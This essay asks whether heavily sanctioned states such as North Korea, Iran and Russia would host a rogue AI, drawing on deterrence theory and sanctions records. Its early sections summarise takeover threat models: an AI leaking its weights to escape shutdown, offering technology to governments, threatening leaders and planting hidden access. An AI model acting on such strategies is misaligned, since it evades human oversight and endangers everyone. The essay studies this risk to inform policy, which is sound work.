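# Whether heavily sanctioned states have anything left to lose by hosting a rogue AI

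## The claim and the three states

A rogue AI is one that acts outside the control of its developers and of any government, and that resists shutdown. It would still need chips, electricity, buildings and people to do repairs, all in particular places. A government can supply all of these and guard them with soldiers. Some writers on AI risk therefore expect an escaped system to look for a host state, meaning one whose government knowingly gives it computers, power or protection on that state's territory. North Korea, Iran and Russia look like natural candidates. Other governments already sanction and condemn all three for other reasons, so the threat of further sanctions seems unlikely to deter them.

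No state is known to have hosted a rogue AI. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reports profound disagreements among his colleagues about whether AI systems will ever escape control in a dangerous way. The nearest real events are incidents such as the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *When AI Escapes* (Limbago, 2026) treats the breach as a case of rogue AI, but no government hosted the agents. Any evidence on hosting is therefore indirect, and comes from deterrence theory, the record of sanctions, and cases that resemble hosting in some respects.

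Because the definition of a host includes the word "knowingly", a system that rents servers under a false company name, or copies itself onto a poorly monitored data centre, has no host, whatever country the machines are in. A government that steals an AI model and keeps it under control is not a host either, because the model is not rogue. Real cases could easily be harder to classify. Officials might wrongly believe that they control a system, or might deliberately avoid asking who is using their servers.

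### Where the idea comes from

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines rogue AIs as systems that pursue goals against human interests, and lists ways they could gain power. Several of these, such as stealing cryptocurrency or hiding copies in data centres, need no government. But the paper also suggests that a rogue AI could ally with states and strengthen them in return for protection and resources. For example, it could give lagging countries advanced weapons technology that they could not otherwise get. The paper names no candidate for such an alliance and does not discuss how the ally's neighbours would respond. It does warn that the AI could build hidden means of access into whatever it develops for its allies.

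Carl Shulman, a researcher who has thought at length about AI takeover, came closer to the outcast-state version in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested that powers that lag behind the frontier of AI may be willing to trade a great deal for the newest capabilities. An AI that has copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's reach could then approach the leaders of countries "on the outs with the world system". He gave North Korea as an example and added China and Russia as other possible partners. They would provide infrastructure and labour in exchange for technology. Shulman granted that trust would be a problem, but thought the AI might get around it by giving the government something whose benefit it could verify at once, and by pointing out that another government may accept if this one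 refuses.

Patel doubted this. He wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China or Russia would refuse the bargain. He found it easier to imagine an AI posing as a criminal gang in need of servers, which would have no host under the definition above. Shulman replied that one might hope so, but that an AI that negotiated better than any human politician would have many arguments available and could also threaten individual leaders. Neither man mentioned sanctions in this exchange. North Korea's isolation seems to matter there because it gives the country a reason to want the technology. This is easily confused with the separate claim that isolation makes punishment easier to bear.

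The fullest treatment is a fictional scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which varies the forecasting group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*. When the president orders the shutdown of Agent-4, an American AI system with hostile goals, it leaks its weights onto the internet and then writes to political leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that Washington wants permanent dominance and offers to help them keep up. It promises that they will be able to see everything it does and shut it down if it ever stops serving the national interest. Agent-4 expects the offer to appeal most to the many governments that have no comparable AI and fear that the United States will leave them behind. The United States and China have their own and so lose less by going without Agent-4.

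*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* describes a hypothetical American response that comes close to testing the outcast argument. The president threatens any host government with public condemnation, the expulsion of its diplomats and wide trade restrictions, which he urges close allies to copy. He also offers to share 15 percent of America's AI computing power among governments that let American inspectors into their large data centres. Close allies accept quickly. Over a dozen other states refuse the inspections and begin to use Agent-4, cautiously and for minor tasks at first. They include Russia and Iran, but also Brazil, India and Pakistan, which are not outcasts. The scenario does not name North Korea.

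The story shows how people who have worked on the question reason about it, not what governments would do, even though the lead author presents these events as the most likely course given the scenario's assumptions. The hosts in the story act because they fear falling behind, and countries with a lot of ordinary trade to lose take the same risk as countries with little. If that is right, heavy sanctions are not what makes a state a likely host, though they might still make the choice easier.

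In the *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, another writer's offshoot of *AI 2027*, many countries make it a crime to pay or assist rogue AIs, but some welcome the extra labour without any such bargain. "Rogue AI" is a broader term there, and includes self-replicating systems that still send their earnings to the people who launched them. Letting such systems work within a country's borders is milder than sheltering an Agent-4, and the country's neighbours might well punish it less.

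### The argument in four premises

Governments have several ways to carry out the kind of threat the fictional president makes. Primary sanctions limit how a government's own people and firms can deal with a target state, such as a rule that stops American companies from buying Iranian oil. Secondary sanctions penalize third-country firms and banks that deal with the target. A Chinese refinery that buys Iranian oil breaks no Chinese law, but the United States can cut it off from American banks. Because so much world trade runs in dollars, that loss can outweigh the profit on the oil. The UN Security Council can also impose sanctions that bind every member state, but it needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Britain, France, Russia or China.

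With these terms in hand, the case for expecting the three states to act as hosts comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The main cost of hosting a rogue AI is outside condemnation and sanctions.
2. For North Korea, Iran and Russia, both are already near their ceiling.
3. So hosting would add little to the costs these states bear.
4. A capable AI offers large gains.

Therefore these states would be willing hosts.

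This argument is a reconstruction. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a rogue AI trading capabilities for protection, and Shulman suggests an isolated state as the trading partner, but neither they nor the AI Futures Project uses existing sanctions as a premise.

According to the third premise, what a state loses by hosting is the punishment it would suffer as a host minus the punishment it suffers anyway. If its current punishment is already close to the most that others can inflict, they have little left to threaten it with. The reasoning holds if the premises it depends on are true, so most of the dispute is about those premises.

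The claim that condemnation and sanctions are the main harm a host state would face leaves out the chance that other states would bomb the data centre or go after the leaders who approved it. It also leaves out the danger from the AI itself. Shulman himself remarked to Patel that the major powers, including Russia, share an interest in AI not overthrowing every human government. He also recalled that the local peoples who joined the Spanish against the Aztecs did most of the fighting and were gradually subjugated afterwards. A government that took this history seriously might see the AI as the greatest danger of hosting it, and already being under sanctions would do nothing to reduce that danger.

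Whether punishment has reached its ceiling is a factual question, and the answer can differ between states. It depends on what each state still sells, to whom, and what other governments have so far chosen not to do. The promise of large gains can influence a leader only if he believes it, and the AI making the promise has a strong reason to exaggerate. Even a sound argument would show only that a state is willing to host. The AI must also want to be hosted there, and one looking for computing power has less to gain from a country with few chips and little spare electricity.

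In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, warn that a powerful rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. Other states could instead put pressure on the AI indirectly, through its host government. A government has territory, an economy and leaders who want to stay alive, and states have long experience of threatening these. But if the likeliest hosts have nothing left to lose, the indirect approach fails as well.

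### North Korea, Iran and Russia

The United States has restricted trade with North Korea since the Korean War began in 1950. Broad international sanctions began in October 2006, when the Security Council passed Resolution 1718 in response to North Korea's first nuclear test. More resolutions followed later tests, and those of 2016 and 2017 went far beyond weapons. They ban North Korean exports of coal, iron ore, textiles and seafood, and cap the country's imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year. They also required other states to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. China and Russia voted for all of these resolutions but have since largely stopped cooperating. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that reported on violations, and eleven governments have since taken over the monitoring through a group outside the UN. In June 2024 Russia signed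 a mutual defence treaty with Pyongyang. The resolutions still formally bind every UN member in late 2026, since the Council could lift them only with American, British and French consent.

American sanctions on Iran began in November 1979, when Washington froze Iranian assets after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. Later administrations added sanctions over Iran's support for armed groups and then over its nuclear programme. From 2006 to 2010 the UN Security Council also imposed sanctions because Iran would not stop enriching uranium. In a 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. In return, the UN sanctions ended and Washington suspended many of its secondary sanctions. The Trump administration left the deal in May 2018 and restored the American sanctions, and from 2019 Iran gradually exceeded the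 agreed limits.

The UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through the procedure known as snapback. Russia or China would have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore them, and the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal had foreseen this. Once a party to the deal notified the Security Council of serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to continue the relief. Vetoing that resolution would therefore bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. Only four of the fifteen Council members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions took effect again a month after the notice. Iran, Russia and China reject the step as invalid, so governments disagree about whether the sanctions are in force. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites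 that June, and a blockade followed in 2026.

Western governments first sanctioned Russia in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. The sanctions that put it in the same category as the other two states followed its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others froze about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut large Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments. They also banned exports of advanced chips to Russia and, from December 2022, tried to cap the price of Russian oil. In October 2025 Washington sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, the two largest Russian oil companies. Russia remains under Western sanctions in late 2026, but China, India and most other governments never joined them. Russia has never faced UN sanctions over the war because it can veto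 them.

The three states differ more than their shared reputation suggests. Russia has more than 140 million people, an economy of over two trillion dollars and thousands of nuclear warheads. Iran has about 90 million people, an economy several times smaller than Russia's and no confirmed nuclear weapon. North Korea has about 26 million people and dozens of warheads. South Korean estimates put its economy in the low tens of billions of dollars, about one percent of Russia's. North Korea has defence treaties with both China and Russia. Iran's partnership treaty with Russia, signed in January 2025, does not commit Russia to fight for Iran, and Russia did not do so when Iran was bombed five months later.

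## What having nothing left to lose means

The claim that a government has nothing left to lose could mean any of three things. The government might have nothing it values. It might have much that it values, but nothing that sanctions can reach. Or other states might be able to take away what it values, but nobody believes they would.

These governments do have things of value. Even in North Korea, the poorest of the three states, the leaders rule a country and own nuclear warheads. They have endured two decades of international sanctions rather than give up the warheads, which they would hardly do if they had nothing to protect. This is compatible with the four-premise argument, however, which requires only that hosting would add little to the harm a state already suffers. That could be true even of a rich state if hosting didn't endanger its wealth.

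A sanctioned government keeps its police, its army, its hold on the country and its trade with any partner that ignores the sanctions. These could be safe because sanctions do not reach them. Its hold may even tighten, since Sabatini and Isard (2025), writing for Chatham House, a London think tank, note that sanctions have sometimes concentrated economic power in the government they targeted. *Sanctions and North Korea* (2024), published by 38 North, a website devoted to the country, treats sanctions as real leverage over Pyongyang only in the unusual circumstances of 2016 and 2017, and the hope of regaining it as nostalgia. If that is right, a new sanctions resolution against North Korea for hosting a rogue AI would change little there. But a war could destroy an army and a police force that trade restrictions cannot reach. Anyone who relies on the limits of sanctions must therefore also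 show that other governments would not respond to hosting with anything stronger.

A regime's possessions could also be safe because nobody would try to take them. In *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that the difficulty in threatening war is to keep the threat from sounding like a bluff. He observed that many territories are not worth a war, and that governments that meant their threats have changed their minds when the time came. An attack on a data centre in North Korea could start a nuclear war, so its leaders might doubt any American president who threatened one. This version of the argument is a prediction about other governments, and it would be just as strong or weak if North Korea were under no sanctions. Past restraint may be a poor guide, since governments that tolerated a nuclear test might not tolerate an AI that they thought could overthrow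 them.

A defender can combine these two claims, arguing, for example, that China will keep North Korea's trade going and that its warheads will keep its leaders safe. But together the claims must cover everything important that the regime values. If other states could inflict a single large loss, and might well do so, the regime still has a lot to lose by hosting, even if every lesser punishment is already in use.

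### Hanged for a sheep as for a lamb

The idea that a heavily punished offender has little reason to hold back is much older than economic sanctions. World Wide Words' *Hanged for a Sheep as a Lamb* traces the proverb to a collection that John Ray published in 1678. Until reforms in the 1820s, stealing a sheep of any size carried the death penalty in England, so a thief who had decided to steal one might as well take a full-grown animal. On 27 March 1786, the authorities in Oxford executed three men for stealing sheep, according to the Bodleian Libraries' *Executions in Oxford* (2016).

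The law gave that thief no marginal deterrence, meaning no added punishment to discourage a further offence. Beccaria observed in his eighteenth-century treatise *Of Crimes and Punishments* that if two crimes do different amounts of harm but carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from the worse one when they gain more from it. He wanted more harmful crimes to carry heavier punishments. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought this principle sound as far as it went, but in *The Rationale of Punishment* he called it "more oracular than instructive" until someone explained what made a punishment proportionate to a crime.

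Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970) put the point in economic terms and apparently gave marginal deterrence its name. Stigler wrote that "marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence." A thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. If courts execute people for minor assault as well as for murder, the penalty does nothing to stop someone who has committed an assault from going on to kill.

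The Security Council has already banned North Korea's coal exports over its weapons tests, so it cannot ban them again if the country hosts a rogue AI. Imposing the ban early was not necessarily a mistake. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) point out in *Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the economic theory, that penalties can rise steeply with harm only if they start low, perhaps too low to deter lesser offences. If the Council had saved the coal ban for something worse than a nuclear test, it would have punished the nuclear test less.

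Marginal deterrence also affects which offence a state chooses if it is going to commit one anyway. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992), by the Harvard legal scholar Steven Shavell, shows that making penalties rise more steeply with harm can be worthwhile, because it steers people who are not deterred towards less harmful acts. A government might, for example, do less harm by ignoring a few self-replicating programs on rented servers than by building a guarded data centre for a hostile system. If other states threatened the same response to both, a government that had already done the first would have less reason to avoid the second. Shavell's result assumes that the authorities are equally likely to catch either offence. He found that the best penalties are equal when the authorities can direct their efforts at a particular offence. Intelligence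 agencies probably can search harder for large data centres than for rented servers, so other states could discourage the worse act by making discovery more likely as well as by threatening a larger penalty.

Polinsky and Shavell make a similar point about kidnappers. Even if the law cannot impose a heavier penalty on kidnappers who kill than on those who do not, the police can discourage killing by working harder to catch the killers. An offender who already faces the heaviest legal penalty can therefore still fear that a further crime will make him more likely to suffer it.

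The proverb also assumes that hanging is the worst the authorities can do, but sanctions are far from the worst that other governments can do. Sanctions are more like fines. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the law should use fines up to the offender's full wealth before it turns to prison, because a fine merely moves money from one person to another, while prisons are expensive to run. On this comparison, a state already under every sanction that other governments can impose still faces the equivalent of prison, which is force. But force is a far greater burden on the states that use it than most sanctions are, so a threat of force is harder to believe.

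How much a state has already suffered is a poor guide to whether others can deter it. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve", because people comply to avoid damage that is still to come. Existing sanctions can therefore influence a state's decision about hosting a rogue AI only if other governments can tighten them, or can offer relief that the state would forfeit by hosting.

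### A rule for the decision

Stigler's essay reproduces a formula from Gary Becker, whose article of 1968 revived the economic study of crime. The value of an offence to the person considering it is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the gain from the offence, f is the fine and p is the probability of detection and conviction. U is the value that the offender attaches to a given sum. With probability p the offender keeps the gain but pays the fine, and otherwise he keeps the gain and pays nothing. For someone who minds a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine as much as a certain fine of $100, the offence is worth Y − pf, so it is worth committing whenever Y is larger than pf.

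The same reasoning gives a rule for a possible host:

host if G > p × L

G is what the regime gains by hosting, p is the probability that other governments detect it, and L is the loss the regime can expect if they do. "Detect" here includes being sure enough of who is responsible to act on it. L is the probability-weighted average loss across the possible responses, and it includes only losses that hosting would add. The sanctions already in force therefore do not appear in the rule and matter only through their effect on G, p or L.

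To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a hypothetical regime's position was worth 100 to it before sanctions and is worth 40 now, and that losing power altogether would leave it with 0. Hosting a rogue AI gains the regime 8, which it keeps even if the hosting is detected. The probability of detection is 0.6.

If the only penalty is further sanctions, with a loss of 5, the expected loss is 0.6 × 5, or 3. The regime gains 8 from hosting, so on average it comes out ahead. The four-premise argument describes this situation.

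Now suppose that other governments might do more, with the following probabilities once they have detected the hosting:

| Response | Probability | Loss to the regime | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further sanctions only | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Loss of trade | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |
| Removal of the regime | 0.2 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 16.5 |

The expected loss is 0.6 × 16.5, or 9.9. This exceeds the gain of 8, so hosting is not worthwhile, even though further sanctions are still the most likely response and would do little harm. Counting only the sanctions row would leave out about 85 percent of this regime's loss from detection. Other penalties can therefore cause large losses even when further sanctions would add little.

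This result is sensitive to the assumptions, though. Hosting becomes worthwhile again if the probability of detection falls below about 48 percent (8 divided by 16.5), so a regime that thought it could hide the AI might agree to host it. Hosting is also worthwhile if the AI can offer a gain of 10 instead of 8.

Much also depends on how likely the regime thinks it is to be overthrown. If it is certain that nobody would remove it, and expects further sanctions in those cases instead, the loss after detection drops from 16.5 to 9.5. The expected loss is then 5.7, and hosting is worthwhile. With the chance of losing trade held at 0.3, hosting stops being worthwhile when the probability of removal after detection rises above about 11 percent. Neither intelligence agencies nor the regime can estimate that probability to within a few points, so two well-informed people could agree about everything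 else in the table and still disagree about whether this state would host.

Assuming that the regime keeps its gain may make the AI's offer look better than it is. If other governments destroyed the data centre as soon as they found it, and the regime had got nothing from the AI by then, its expected gain would fall to 0.4 × 8, or 3.2, barely more than the expected loss of 3 from further sanctions alone. An AI that understood this would try to give the regime something of lasting value early.

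The rule also assumes that a regime that refuses the AI will not be punished for hosting it. Polinsky and Shavell show that mistakenly punishing the innocent weakens deterrence, because it shrinks the difference in expected punishment between offending and not offending. If the regime in the table had a 12 percent chance of suffering the same penalties without hosting, hosting would raise its expected loss by only 7.9, slightly less than the gain from hosting. A threat therefore works better alongside assurance, a believable promise not to punish a state that refuses the AI.

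### How past sanctions weaken later threats

In one respect, the example supports the four-premise argument, because sanctions reduce what the regime can lose by hosting. Removal would lose it only 40, since sanctions have already reduced its position from 100 to 40. Without sanctions, it would lose 100. With the rest of the table unchanged, the loss after detection would then be 28.5 and the expected loss 17.1. Hosting would be worth the risk only if the regime gained more than 17.1, compared with 9.9 under sanctions. If the gain were 8, the probability of detection would have to be below about 28 percent.

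Shavell (1986) analysed the same effect in accident law in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can pay only $30,000, so liability for the full amount deters him no more than liability for $30,000 would. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because most of those losses would fall on other people. In Shavell's model, people who are liable for any accident they cause take more care the more they own, and those who own little enough take none.

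A government that hosts a rogue AI can lose at most everything it has, while the harm to the rest of the world could be far greater. This is true even of rich states, since none could compensate the world for a global catastrophe, but a regime already impoverished by sanctions has less to lose. Other governments cannot restore deterrence simply by announcing a harsher punishment, because they cannot take more than the regime has. They can make punishment more likely, or let the regime recover something it would be afraid to lose.

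The size of this effect is uncertain. Sanctions reduce a country's income, but its rulers' enjoyment of power need not fall in proportion. If, as Sabatini and Isard report, sanctions sometimes leave a government with more control over a shrinking economy, holding power might still be worth 80 or 90 to its rulers, and they would fear removal nearly as much as before. The drop from 100 to 40 is an assumption, and it may measure the country's loss rather than the rulers'.

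### Whose gains and losses

A general, a central banker and a factory worker in the same state would all put different numbers in the table, and the worker has no say in the decision. Critics of the rule can therefore object that it treats the state as if it were one actor with one scale of value.

Polinsky and Shavell note that many offenses involve two parties, such as a company and its employee. If both can pay, it does not matter which of them the court fines, because they can divide the cost between themselves by contract. Citizens have no such contract with a dictatorship. The government can pass the cost of lost trade on to them through shortages and inflation, and they cannot demand compensation or resign.

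Suppose the rulers in the example feel only a quarter of the loss of trade, so that it counts as 5 for them instead of 20. Their loss after detection then falls to 12, and their expected loss to 7.2. The rulers would now gain from hosting, even though the country as a whole would be worse off.

Rulers cannot always pass the cost on so easily. Harrell (2024), writing for the Brookings Institution, describes a bargain in which Russians accepted Vladimir Putin's authoritarian rule in return for economic stability. The price cap on Russian oil and the sanctions on large banks were an attempt to make him choose between paying for the war and keeping that bargain. Public hardship is a much greater political danger to rulers who depend on such a bargain than to those who rely mainly on fear and surveillance. A trade embargo could therefore frighten one government and barely worry another, even if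 it cut both countries' incomes by the same amount.

Putting everything on one scale creates another problem. In the example, a gain of 8 and a loss of 40 imply that the regime would accept up to a one-in-five chance of losing power in exchange for the AI's help, if nothing else were at stake. That is a very large risk for a ruler who is secure today. Many rulers would probably refuse it, which suggests that the example either overstates what the AI offers or understates what power is worth to them. But a leader who expects to fall anyway may take risks larger than the rule allows.

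The objection is right that a country's average losses are the wrong thing to put into the rule, but the rule is still useful if an analyst applies it to whoever actually decides, using that person's own gains and losses. Leaders may care about their personal safety in ways that national statistics do not capture. If the army, the security service and the ruler must all agree, hosting has to leave each of them better off, and any one of them with much to lose can block it. If the security service can shelter the AI on its own authority, hosting has to benefit only the security service, which might gain a powerful tool while other ministries lose the trade.

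## Sanctions that have not yet been used

In August 2026 the US Treasury began a new round of sanctions on Iran, called Operation Economic Outcast. Alan Eyre, an American diplomat who had helped negotiate over Iran's nuclear programme until 2015, doubted that it could add much, because "there are no new sanctions that are effective." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would not say when Iran's biggest trading partners might face secondary sanctions. "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" he asked. The two men's remarks, both quoted in WXXI News' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent unveils new U.S. economic sanctions to isolate Iran* (2026), are hard to reconcile. If Eyre is right, Iran has reached the ceiling that the four-premise argument assumes. But Bessent was talking about a powerful sanction that he was reluctant to use because of the damage it could do to the global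 financial system.

### The available steps

The mildest step is listing, in which a government freezes the assets of a named person, company or ship and forbids its own citizens to deal with them. Listing takes a government little effort, but it is easy to evade. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in Business Standard's *Dozens of Chinese, Hong Kong firms hit by Trump admin's Iran sanctions* that new firms appear faster than governments can list them. He said the dozens the Treasury had just named "exist in a universe of tens of thousands."

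Trade bans cover whole products instead of single firms. Exclusion from payment systems makes it harder to pay for the remaining trade. A foreign bank can lose its connection to SWIFT or its correspondent accounts, the accounts it keeps at American banks to send and receive dollars. Secondary sanctions can threaten any third-country company with that loss, but hitting a large bank or refinery also hurts its many customers who have no ties to the target.

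Confiscation goes further than freezing, because a state still owns its frozen reserves and may get them back. Navies can also stop and search ships, but on the high seas they normally need the consent of the country where the ship is registered, and boarding without it risks a fight.

The table shows roughly how far other governments had gone by late 2026.

| Step | North Korea | Iran | Russia |
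|---|---|---|---|
| Listing people and firms | Extensive and growing | Extensive and growing | Extensive |
| Trade bans | UN bans on main exports, caps on oil imports | Near-total US embargo, no UN ban on oil exports | Western bans on many goods, no UN bans |
| Exclusion from payment systems | Banks off SWIFT since 2017 | Most banks off SWIFT | Many large banks off SWIFT |
| Secondary sanctions on foreign banks and refiners | Small banks only | One large private Chinese refinery, several banks, no large Chinese bank | A few refiners and small banks, no large Chinese bank |
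| Confiscation of reserves | Few known reserves to take | Some, through American courts | Income only |
| Inspection of ships | Mostly with the consent of the ship's home country | US naval blockade | Occasional European boardings |

No large Chinese bank appears in the table, and every large sum left to confiscate is Russian. The reasons differ by state.

### Large banks and refineries

The United States came close to sanctioning the big targets in April 2026. It sanctioned the Dalian refinery of Hengli Petrochemical, one of China's largest independent refineries, which can process about 400,000 barrels of crude a day. It also warned banks in China, Hong Kong, Oman and the United Arab Emirates that doing business with Iran could bring secondary sanctions. But with the war around the Persian Gulf pushing up oil prices, the Treasury was also issuing temporary sanctions waivers for Russian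 oil and a one-time waiver for Iranian oil already at sea, according to WTOP News' *US imposes sanctions on a China-based oil refinery and 40 shippers* (2026). The United States could have kept both restrictions in place, but American drivers would have paid more for fuel.

Since August the Treasury has mostly chosen banks whose loss would not disturb the world economy. It proposed ending the correspondent accounts of Banque Misr UAE. Xinhua's *U.S. imposes new economic sanctions on Iran* (2026) reports the Treasury's claim that the bank handled about $1.8 billion between January 2024 and June 2026 for 103 companies that may belong to Iran's shadow banking networks. In October the Treasury targeted an Iraqi and a Cuban bank, according to Report's *US expands sanctions against Iran, targets Cuban and Iraqi banks* (2026). U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping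 Iran Evade Sanctions* announces penalties on VTB, a much larger Russian bank. But Washington had already blocked VTB in February 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, so the new listing probably changed little. Eyre's remark would lead one to expect this kind of repetition.

In November the Treasury's financial crimes unit identified nearly 15 billion dollars of activity between January 2025 and August 2026, or about 750 million dollars a month, that it considered potentially linked to Iranian shadow banking (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*). Some of the money may not be Iranian, and stopping it would take cooperation from banks in several countries. But if Iran moves anything like this much money, it still has something to lose from tougher enforcement.

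Sanctioning a large Chinese bank would do about the same damage to the American economy whether the offence was buying oil or sheltering a rogue AI. But Washington would have much more reason to accept that damage if its officials thought the AI could threaten their own government, so its past restraint over oil is weak evidence of what it would do. A serious obstacle is that Washington would probably want Beijing's help against the AI, and cutting off China's banks could make that help harder to get. The threat of sanctions might be more useful than the sanctions themselves, provided Beijing believed it. The sanctions experts in Raufoglu's *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?* thought the August campaign could work only if Washington acted on its threats.

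### The frozen Russian reserves

The Russian central bank's money is the largest single sum that other governments could still take from the three states. The European Union froze the share held in its member states soon after the 2022 invasion. Most of that share is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) puts Euroclear's holding at 204 billion euros. At first the EU had to renew the freeze every six months, and one member state could have blocked the renewal. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite.

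Russia still owns the money frozen at Euroclear. Euroclear invests it, and the EU takes most of the income to support Ukraine, on the theory that this income does not belong to Russia. These payments had reached 8 billion euros by August 2026. Taking the principal would be confiscation, which the EU has avoided.

The Bank of Russia has gone to court in both Russia and the EU. In May 2026 a Moscow court awarded it 18.2 trillion roubles, about 251 billion dollars, from Euroclear. The company does not recognise the court's jurisdiction, according to TASS's *Euroclear refuses to unfreeze Russian Central Bank's assets*. In September the bank challenged an EU regulation that prevents it from recovering the money, as the state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). It has also asked a Belgian court to send a bailiff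 to Euroclear's headquarters for documents, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026).

Europe's reluctance has legal and financial causes. International law generally protects a foreign central bank's property from seizure. Other governments might move their reserves out of euros if Russia lost its own. Even moving the Russian assets to a different custodian would create legal and business risks for Euroclear. EU officials looking for ways to fund Ukraine told the Kyiv Independent in October 2026 that using the assets was their least desired option.

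The sum is roughly a tenth of what Russia produces in a year. But the threat of confiscation can deter Moscow only to the extent that it still expects to recover the money. If it put the chance of recovery at one in five, confiscation would cost it about 41 billion euros on average, rather than the full 204 billion. Making the freeze indefinite made it harder for Russia to escape, but probably also reduced Russia's hope of repayment and so weakened any threat to confiscate. The lawsuits suggest that the Bank of Russia has not given up, though they cost little compared with the sum at stake and may be meant mainly to discourage confiscation.

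A threat to confiscate Russia's frozen reserves would also need an assurance that Russia could protect them by complying. The G7 has said the reserves will stay frozen until Russia pays for the damage in Ukraine, so European governments could hardly promise to return the money just because Russia had turned away a rogue AI. They could promise not to confiscate it yet, but that is a much weaker offer.

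### North Korea and the end of the UN panel

The UN has not used every possible sanction on North Korea either. In September 2017 the United States circulated a draft resolution that would have banned oil sales to the country and allowed navies to stop certain ships by force. China and Russia objected, and the Security Council settled for limits on oil sales, and for inspections at sea with the consent of the country where the ship was registered. In May 2022, after new missile tests, China and Russia vetoed an American draft that would have lowered the oil caps.

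A tighter resolution would matter only if somebody enforced it. From 2009 to 2024, an eight-member UN Panel of Experts investigated violations. It documented hundreds of cases in which North Korea evaded sanctions to raise money or buy parts for its weapons, according to *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London. A Russian veto ended the panel, but the Security Council committee that runs the sanctions list has continued its work, and it amended one entry on 13 November 2026 (Mr. Sanctions, *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List*, 2026).

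The eleven governments that took over the monitoring call their group the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Their September 2026 report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, covers North Koreans working abroad, whom every UN member should have sent home by the end of 2019. The team estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 are still abroad in at least 17 countries, including 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia. Their work earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Some build military drones in Russian factories, and Russia has issued student visas to disguise workers as students.

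The high estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the low one, which suggests how little outsiders know about this trade. The MSMT draws on its members' own information and on public sources, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. Its members say in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* that they want the UN panel back, but Russia could veto that as well. Weaker monitoring also lowers the probability of detection in the rule for hosting. A panel that traced ships and front companies might notice North Korea importing equipment for a large data centre. Intelligence agencies might notice without a panel, but they would have more trouble publishing their evidence and persuading other governments to believe it.

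In October the United States, the EU and Australia sanctioned more targets over North Korea's cyber operations and overseas workers. Pyongyang replied that sanctions and pressure would not work, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A government would say this whether or not the sanctions hurt, so the reply is poor evidence either way. The labour figures are better evidence. North Korea would lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year, without any new resolution, if China and Russia enforced the ban on North Korean workers that they voted for in 2017. China sent home 10,000 to 20,000 workers between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026.

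### Which states give in

Even if other governments have sanctions left, using them may not change what a state does. Counting past successes is misleading because it leaves out states that gave up their plans after a threat and were never sanctioned. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, therefore studied which states began nuclear weapons programmes. He analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new data set of American sanctions over nuclear weapons, and examined South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

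In the late 1970s, new American laws made the threat of sanctions over nuclear weapons programmes credible. Nicholas Miller found that from then on, states that relied on the United States for their economy and security were less likely to start a programme. Sanctions did not stop programmes already under way. According to Brown University's profile of him, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

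When the threat of sanctions works, the success is easy to miss because no sanctions are imposed. Suppose ten states are considering building a nuclear bomb. Eight depend on American trade and protection, and drop the idea when threatened with sanctions. The other two go ahead and continue despite being sanctioned. Anyone who looks only at imposed sanctions will find two failures, although the threat prevented eight programmes.

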